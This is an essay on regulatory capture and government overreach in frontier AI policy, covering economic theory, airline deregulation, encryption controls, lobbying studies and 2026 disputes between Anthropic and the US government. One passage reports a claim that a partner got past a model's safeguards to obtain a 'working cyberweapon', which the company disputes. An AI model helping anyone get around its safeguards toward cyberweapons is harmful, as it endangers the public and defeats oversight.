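In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies capture theory to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. But Stigler also noticed that small companies tend to do better in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for small developers in the frontier AI laws seem to follow the same pattern.

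### Peltzman's politician

Stigler's theory didn't easily explain why industries don't get everything they want. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, who had earlier estimated how many fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 amendments, published a more general version in which consumers also have some influence.

Suppose an official sets the price p in an industry whose profit π depends on that price, so π = f(p). The official's political support is M(p, π). It falls when the price rises, because consumers are annoyed, and it rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. The official gets the most support at the price where

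∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) · f′(p) = 0.

Industry profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing. Because the cut also pleases consumers, the official makes it. The regulated price ends up below the monopoly price, though usually above the competitive one.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes Peltzman's later view that even rules that do more good than harm can weaken competition. His examples include the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but imposed costs that drove many small banks out. On this view, a frontier AI rule could help Google and still do the public more good than harm.

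### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why some regulations attract odd combinations of supporters. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked these laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could help pay for the politicians' campaigns.

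The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists, and executives who want protection from startups as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that a law is bad. A law that closes liquor stores on Sundays might reduce drunk driving even if bootleggers profit from it. The comparison also applies to opponents of regulation, since a company that dislikes safety rules can let people who sincerely care about free speech or small business make its case.

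### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Nearly every policy makes somebody richer, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. They would require a claim of capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong.
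2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested lawyer expected them to.

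They also distinguish degrees of capture. In weak capture, special interests make a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Most recent accusations of capture in other industries have been of this kind, although many people still associate the word "capture" with barriers to entry.

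The first requirement is especially hard to meet for AI because people disagree about what the rules are for. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims in statutes that Congress has passed as the standard. For frontier models, only the state laws provide such a standard.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly where and what they could charge. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation Twenty Years Success Counting* reports that existing airlines supported the board's creation, and that one executive asked Congress for protection from "destructive competition".

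The board gave those airlines permanent rights to the routes they already flew. It let in no new national airline for the next four decades, while passenger traffic grew by roughly 15% a year (Borenstein and Rose, 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*). An airline that wanted to fly a route another airline already served had to show that its entry would not hurt the incumbent. By 1958, a single airline carried at least 90% of the passengers on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together carried at least that share on another 57.

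*Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation* (Navasarkian, 2022) describes how Continental Airlines asked the Civil Aeronautics Board for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, went eight years without getting it, and then sued. The board also approved general fare increases but usually rejected discounts, partly because discounts put competitors at a disadvantage. Airlines that flew only within California, which the board did not control, charged about half as much on similar routes.

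This looks like a clear case of capture, and Carpenter and Moss agree that it probably comes closest to meeting their standard. Even here, they find it hard to prove that the airlines' efforts caused the board's decisions. Many officials in the 1930s sincerely believed that competition was ruining industries, and Congress had told the board to promote aviation, so the board would have favoured incumbents to some extent even without pressure from the airlines.

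The airlines also didn't get to keep all the money. The board steered profitable new routes to weaker airlines and rewarded those that served unprofitable towns. Since airlines could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and by the early 1970s about half their seats were empty. Peltzman's model fits this better than Stigler's.

### After deregulation

In 1975 Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. The board's own experiments with discounts and charter flights went well, and President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to run it. In 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the big airlines had opposed this. The board closed at the end of 1984.

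Airline deregulation is hard to explain if the industry controlled its regulator. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine, 1981) argues that officials often do try to serve the public but that interest groups mislead them, and that the resulting mistakes tend to come to light and get corrected. Levine had worked for Kahn at the board, so he had a stake in this flattering account. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarizes a similar account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in which the industry did capture the regulators but politicians exposed them with help from economists. In either case, the correction was slow, taking forty years.

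Navasarkian cites estimates that deregulation halved average fares. These probably overstate its effect, since fares had already been falling as jets replaced propeller aircraft. But the share of seats that airlines filled did rise, from about 50% in the early 1970s to 74% in 2003.

Competition after deregulation had its own problems. The American Prospect's *Confessions Airline Deregulator* (1992) points to World Airways, which could fly between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20% less than American or United but still went out of business. The big airlines had national hub networks and could limit fare cuts to the routes where a newcomer appeared. According to Econlib's *Airline Deregulation*, the Department of Transportation found in 1990 that fares at the eight most concentrated hubs averaged 18.7% above those on similar routes elsewhere. Today four airlines carry more than two-thirds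 of domestic traffic. Borenstein and Rose considered such problems and still found little reason to regret deregulation.

Congress could abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board without making flying more dangerous, because a different agency, the FAA, handled safety. An AI agency with power over releases would be harder to dismantle, because refusing a model on safety grounds would also keep a competitor out of the market.

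### How influence works

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about how companies influence American rules. The interviews were held in early 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. The paper sorts their answers into 15 mechanisms, most of which belong to five broader channels.

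**Lobbying**, which includes private dinners, briefings and meetings, came up in 13 interviews. One interviewee said politicians feel they have to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Trade associations can make one company's preference look like the view of a whole industry. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

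The experts interviewed worried most about companies' **control of technical information**. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed much less about the model than it had about earlier ones. Companies can also influence which questions officials ask. If a developer persuades an agency to measure safety by how often a chatbot refuses a list of harmful requests, the agency may never examine what the model does when it runs unattended for a week. Experts mentioned some form of this agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews.

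*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this worry, that businesses overwhelm officials with technical evidence, by examining 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. It found evidence against this. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

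Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of influence. A company's most valuable information is often unpublished, and the company can share it in a meeting. The study also doesn't measure whether agencies changed their minds. Its findings are more damaging to companies that demand "evidence-based" policy but submit little evidence than to the idea of capture.

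**Jobs** can influence officials even when nobody makes an offer, because an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy it. The experts' favourite example was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who took a stake in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has also joined. Their moves don't show that either did anyone a favour in office.

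**Research funding** matters because academics who study large models need computing power that few universities can afford. Experts raised it as a channel of influence in 10 interviews. Without paying anyone to change an opinion, a company can give money, computers and invitations to researchers who already agree with it, so that officials hear from them more often than from their critics.

**A shared outlook** is the hardest channel to detect, because the official may not notice it. Levine repeats an anonymous regulator's story about a man who arrives in Washington from Indianapolis expecting to be important. Nobody cares who he is except some charming and knowledgeable people from the industry he regulates. In seven of the interviews about AI, people worried about the status of technical experts and famous executives, whom politicians like to be seen with.

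Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules, and only three interviews covered the use of rules against competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. But the interviews took place before any state had a frontier AI law. The experts also picked mechanisms from a list the interviewer showed them, so the counts are best treated as a list of mechanisms to look for.

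### A longer list of mechanisms

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common specific complaints were that companies disregarded or misinterpreted existing laws.

The total is a poor measure of how much capture there is. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had gathered because the subject interested them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those, but in only 3% of the articles from a more systematic search of Reuters. The categories are also hard to apply. The two people reading each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their answers.

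The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking privacy law. A company that breaks a privacy law may deserve a large fine, but that does not mean it has captured a regulator or lawmaker. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure its extent.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

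The best-known accusation of capture in AI came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, and he repeated the accusation in 2026.

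Dario Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He also pointed to the law's exemption for smaller developers. He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The last point is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could want more startups that buy access to Claude and fewer that train competing models. The exemption is a better answer, since it spares small rivals the law's main duties.

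Sacks can easily show action, as Carpenter and Moss's standard requires, because Anthropic lobbies openly and has published its own draft rules. Intent is harder to show, since the company's founders were warning about these dangers before they had a product to protect. They may have been both sincere and self-interested, as Yandle's story allows, but the standard requires evidence that Anthropic meant to push policy away from the public interest.

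The claim that Anthropic caused the state AI bills is weaker still. Legislators in all fifty states introduced AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes and other subjects far from Anthropic's concerns. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 without Anthropic's support. The company then asked for changes that weakened the bill and may have served its own interests, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of the changes.

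Nor has Washington behaved like a government that Anthropic controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market.

Some critics extend the charge of capture to the people who check Anthropic's work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in the company and is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the organisation that gives away much of Moskovitz's money, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. An evaluator that relied on such donors might hesitate to offend Anthropic even if it received no money from the company.

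METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. Its October review, which found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, is hard to square with the idea that it works for the company. Still, money isn't the only channel. Evaluators and safety staff at the companies often come from the same small community, and they may share assumptions that an outsider would question. (Sacks had ties of his own. He is a venture capitalist, and he advised the White House under ethics waivers that covered some of his technology investments. He denied any conflict of interest.)

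### A coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI. Supporters argue that no company can safely slow down alone, but the proposal sounds to an antitrust lawyer like competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

If five developers agreed not to release a better model for six months, their customers would have to wait, and none of the five would lose business to the others. American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements, and good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s a national society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said the engineers should make it to Congress instead.

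Companies may legally take such arguments to Congress, even together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on a campaign by railways that had helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. It held that the railways had not broken antitrust law by seeking government action, even if they wanted to hurt their competitors in the trucking industry. In the coal case of 1965, the Court extended the same protection to the union and the large mining companies.

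Amodei can lawfully ask for a law that slows everyone down, but agreeing privately with his rivals to slow down could expose them to antitrust suits. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge a joint project, though a customer could still sue. A law would be safer for the companies, and legislators would have to approve it in public.

Whether a slowdown served Anthropic's interests would depend on its design. A freeze on training larger models would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, because one in fifth place could not catch up by building a larger model. Requiring developers to pass a safety test before going further would be much harder to describe as a cartel, because the fifth-place company could overtake the leader by passing first.

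### Capture that weakens rules

Many AI companies and investors have spent money to prevent rules on AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, back Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

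A group like this can change policy without winning many elections. If it spends $10 million against one legislator, a hundred others learn that sponsoring an AI bill might bring similar spending against them, and some may decide to work on something else. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

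Preemption is another way to weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking agencies blocked states from applying their mortgage laws to national lenders before the financial crisis. Companies that want Congress to override state AI laws may simply want one set of rules for the whole country. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 is harder to defend on those grounds, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Some companies wanted the moratorium, but the Senate rejected it.

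Europe provides better evidence of a shift. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 model were not high-risk in themselves and should not automatically face the AI Act's strictest duties. *Time* obtained the document and reported on it the following year. Earlier drafts of the law had suggested treating such systems as high-risk, but the final version instead added separate duties for general-purpose models. The document shows that OpenAI lobbied for this shift, and policy moved in that direction, but other companies and some governments wanted the same change. It is also debatable whether the change hurt the public, since separate duties may suit these models better.

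Companies can use safety as an argument against oversight. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025, as Tran and colleagues summarise them, that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. A developer might say that its new filter blocks dangerous requests and that a law would only make the filter harder to improve. Officials who can't test the filter have to take the developer's word for it. The voluntary agreement that President Trump announced in September 2026, while senators were drafting a binding bill, is the kind of outcome Yew and Judge warn about.

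Proving that companies caused that outcome would be difficult. Trump had favoured light regulation since his 2024 campaign, which he won. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had some say in it. But most Americans tell pollsters they want binding rules on AI, and few chose a president on that issue.

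Private access is hard to assess. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly had a call with Trump that critics cite as an example of the industry's influence. To count the call as evidence of capture, one would need to know what Zuckerberg asked for and what Trump would have done without it. American lobbying reports would not help, because they don't list individual conversations, and an executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying for his company doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

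Senior officials at the European Commission must publish their meetings with lobbyists. Researchers used these records to calculate that 77% of the officials' registered meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. No American law requires the White House to publish enough information for the same calculation.

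## How governments stretch regulatory powers

Officials can misuse a regulatory power without any company asking them to. An agency with too little to do may look for new work, officials facing a new problem may use a law that Congress wrote for an old one, and leaders with wide discretion may use it to punish a company they dislike. A remedy for one kind of misuse may not prevent another. For example, a short list of duties restrains an agency that wants more of them, but it does not stop a president who wants to punish a particular company.

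### An agency in search of work

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created an agency called the Frontier Model Division. In 2024 Dean Ball, who later helped write the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, questioned what work the agency would have. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that the FBI and the state attorney general would take over if models caused real catastrophes, and that otherwise the staff would file safety certificates and worry about how to prove their worth.

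Ball then imagines that many parents start teaching their children at home with AI. Public schools lose pupils, the teachers' unions are alarmed, and legislators turn to the division because it understands the models. The division has no authority over education, but it holds the developer's safety certificate, and its staff can always find something to question because experts disagree so much about good safety practice. They write a stern letter or encourage a lawsuit, and the following year grateful legislators give them more staff and wider powers.

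Governments can stretch regulatory powers without anyone breaking the law, but doing so depends on vague duties, and SB 1047 contained some. The bill's proposed Frontier Model Division could have changed, at will, how much computing power brought a fine-tuned model under its authority, though legislators dropped the division before they passed the bill. SB 53 leaves much less room for this because officials have no compliance certificate to question and no power to refuse a model's release.

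The idea that agencies seek growth goes back to the economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that officials want larger budgets because pay, prestige and power tend to come with them. Legislators can't see what an agency's work costs, so the agency can offer them a take-it-or-leave-it package.

Suppose legislators value Q inspections a year at aQ − bQ², and each inspection costs c. The best number is the one at which the last inspection is worth just what it costs:

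a − 2bQ = c, so Q = (a − c)/2b.

An agency that wants the largest possible budget keeps adding inspections until their total value only just covers their total cost:

aQ − bQ² = cQ, so Q = (a − c)/b.

The agency does exactly twice as many inspections as would be best. If 50 would be best, it does 100, and the losses on the second 50 cancel the gains from the first 50.

Agencies usually ask for more money. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that runs export controls, was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). The request fits Niskanen's view that officials want bigger budgets, but the gap does not fit his prediction that they will do too much. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress he did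 not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The wider evidence is also mixed. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that American officials earned very little extra pay from working in a fast-growing agency. The political scientist James Q. Wilson collected cases of agencies refusing work, such as J. Edgar Hoover keeping the FBI out of drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Niskanen himself later decided that officials care more about having spare money in the budget than about its total size, which predicts waste more than expansion.

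Agencies do outlive their original jobs, though. President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to bring electricity to farms, and Congress added telephones in 1949. Nearly every farm had electricity by the end of the 1950s, but the agency's successor now finances broadband. Legislators approved these extensions because rural voters liked them. This supports Ball's account, in which legislators know what they are paying for, better than Niskanen's.

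### Encryption as a weapon

In the early 1990s American law still treated encryption software as a munition, a rule from a time when mainly armies and spies used codes. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department. By then banks, shops and ordinary computer users needed encryption too, but officials generally allowed exports of mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

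Export controls on encryption served a normal purpose for an export law by helping the National Security Agency (NSA) keep reading foreign messages. They also served a domestic purpose that was not normal for such a law, which was to help the FBI keep tapping criminals' phones. The controls affected Americans because many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and sold the one with weak encryption at home as well.

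In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a more direct answer to the FBI's problem. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls with a strong 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and listen. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy it for its own phones and make it easy to export. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking police access. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip.

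Officials then pursued the same aim through export licences. From January 1997 a company could export software with 56-bit keys for two years if it promised to develop products that let police recover the keys. Congress's 1994 wiretapping law did not require phone companies to unlock encryption customers had added. The administration was now using an export law to redesign products that Americans used at home, without asking Congress for that power.

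The controls also restricted publishing. The State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. Under the rules, officials could refuse a licence on little more than their own view of national security, they faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first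 and the rehearing never took place. The case left no binding appeals ruling on the controls.

From January 2000, the new rules let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. The Bernstein case was only one reason for the change. Foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and in 1998 a civil liberties group had built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

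The stretched power was eventually narrowed again, though this took most of a decade. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who uses the encryption controls as an example of how limits on software exports generally fail. The encryption controls failed partly because anyone could copy the code, or even retype it from a book. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, but a developer can shut off access to a model that runs only on its own servers in an evening.

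### The June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. Commerce may set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and it may require a licence where an item could reach military-intelligence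 users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used the interim-controls power before.

Whether either power applies depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software generally doesn't. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked authority over it.

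Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the best argument for the government. A foreign company can send a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, so giving someone access may in effect hand over the technology. But under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay concludes that treating a chatbot's reply as a release of the model is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

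The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain what he called a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

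Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government did not publish its evidence. Even if the danger was as bad as Sacks described, the order went far beyond its legal grounds. A rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Britain. Rozenshtein points out that the order might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

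On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the export law requires before the government controls an emerging technology, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, are Republican backers of the FRONTIER Act. Kessler later told another House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

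Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW, and said it would let officials test its future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials had made a similar trade in 1997, when they offered export permission in exchange for promises about product design that no statute required.

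The courts again did not settle the legal question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23. It dropped the case once the models became available again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### Licensing without a licence

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Axios' source said that the model had abilities like those of Mythos and that officials wanted adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

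When news outlets reported that officials had cleared the full launch, the White House disputed that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies decide when to release their models. This was legally correct, since no statute would have stopped OpenAI from launching on its original date.

But Kessler described the arrangement differently in mid-July, when a Democratic congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. His answer sounds like a threat, coming from the head of the enforcement agency. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's June executive order.

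FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system and complains that even the administration doesn't know the requirements. The Center for American Progress thinks restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a secret process would let a president give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or delay a company that competes with one his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but it would be hard to find out without the rules, which the administration had still not published by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

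### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

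A customer can refuse a supplier's terms and buy from someone else. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it used a rarely invoked supply-chain law to label the supplier a risk. The label also restricted what other companies could use, which made it look more like a punishment than a purchasing decision.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The judge noted that the government had also considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The government had also kept negotiating a contract with the company just after acting against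 it. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Press Rundown reports in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to consider it a security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

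The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend one of the two labels while the case went on. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. That label was still in place at the end of September, after Anthropic had spent more than six months in court, and most companies would give in long before a final ruling.

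Some people saw the June export order as part of the same feud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes caution somewhat more likely, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. Still, the government treated Anthropic more harshly by issuing an order that threatened criminal penalties rather than a request.

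### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to fire them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* it sided with the president. According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

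A new AI commission with long fixed terms and members from both parties would therefore offer little protection, because the president could fire anyone who held back a favoured company's model or released a disfavoured company's. The decision changes almost nothing for the FRONTIER Act, because the Act gives its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom presidents could always dismiss.

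A democratic argument for this arrangement is that voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, for a bad decision. But they have to know about the decision first, and the June order was a private letter that became public only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published it.

Congress can still limit what the regulator may do, whoever runs it. Under Thomas's proposal, a government supervisor would have to give reasons for its rulemaking, stay within a fixed list of subjects and defend its decisions in court. Board members of a separate industry body would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so that each term would outlast a presidential term.

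### Do modest rules lead to severe ones?

Some critics accept that a disclosure law is harmless and oppose it anyway, because they expect it to lead to something worse. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, took such arguments seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For Volokh, a slippery slope exists when a decision you might like makes it more likely that other people will later make a decision you would oppose. He describes several ways this can happen, of which four seem relevant to AI:

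- **Lower costs.** A gun register gives police a list of owners, which makes confiscation cheaper. A law that makes developers publish safety frameworks likewise gives a later auditor something to check.
- **Changed attitudes.** People may take the existence of a law as evidence that the government ought to be involved.
- **Small steps.** Each new rule may differ too little from the last for anyone to organise against it.
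- **Political power.** A law can create groups that want more of it, as licensed AI assessors might want more compulsory assessments.

At first glance, 2025 and 2026 look like a slippery slope. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which only required disclosure. By autumn 2026, Anthropic, House members and Senate negotiators had all proposed some federal power to stop a dangerous model.

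Calls for stronger rules came before California's disclosure law, SB 53. Matheny called for licences in 2023, and SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. California passed SB 53 partly because SB 1047 had failed.

New evidence explains the timing better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos, which led to the June executive order. Anthropic said it had decided that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because of the speed of AI progress. The break-ins followed. None of this evidence depended on SB 53, whose incident reports won't reach the public even in summary until 2027. Washington had no frontier disclosure law, yet it became the first American government to force a frontier model off the market.

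SB 53 made the later proposals easier to write. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold and much of the same structure, and Illinois added an audit to duties that California had already defined. Many supporters of disclosure said they wanted it to inform later rules. Critics who oppose any approval power therefore have some reason to count this against a disclosure law, though the effect looks small compared with that of Mythos.

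Refusing a modest law can also lead to a severe one. A reader replying to Ball's essay worried that if California had no AI regulator when a scandal broke, politicians would panic and write a broader law. That is speculation too, but it fits the events of June 2026 fairly well, when officials had no suitable law and used one that let them cut off the whole world. The encryption controls show that rules can also be loosened once their costs are obvious and fall on somebody powerful.

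### Limits on discretion

Most of the remedies are standard in administrative law. The table compares the June order with the emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

| Safeguard | June 2026 export order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of risks | Broad national security grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk only |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | A finding, and evidence at a hearing |
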